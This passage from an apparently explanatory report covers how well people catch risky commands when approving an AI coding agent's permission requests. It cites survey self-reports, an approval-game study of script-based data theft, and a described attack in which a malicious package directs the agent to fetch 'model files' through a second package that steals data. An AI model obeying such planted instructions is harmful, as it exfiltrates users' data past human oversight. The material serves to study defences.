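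The survey can't establish how often people read requests, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media and relied on self-reports. Seventy per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal rate of 13.6% in Anthropic's test, even allowing for the test's different participants and artificial tasks. Practitioners may remember the risky requests they examined better than the many they clicked through.

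### Commands that look ordinary

Players of the browser game missed "npm run analyze" more often than any other threat. Like "python3 setup.py", the command looks routine but runs a stored script. The agent's history, just above the request, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but players still approved the command 65% of the time. They missed the three attacks that used stored scripts 53% of the time, compared with 28% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

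A history can help only if it contains some sign of a problem. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe. But he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop one kind of attack. A malicious software package could tell the agent to use a second package to fetch some "model files" before running its tests, and the second package would secretly steal data. The command would look like ordinary preparation to a person too. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.
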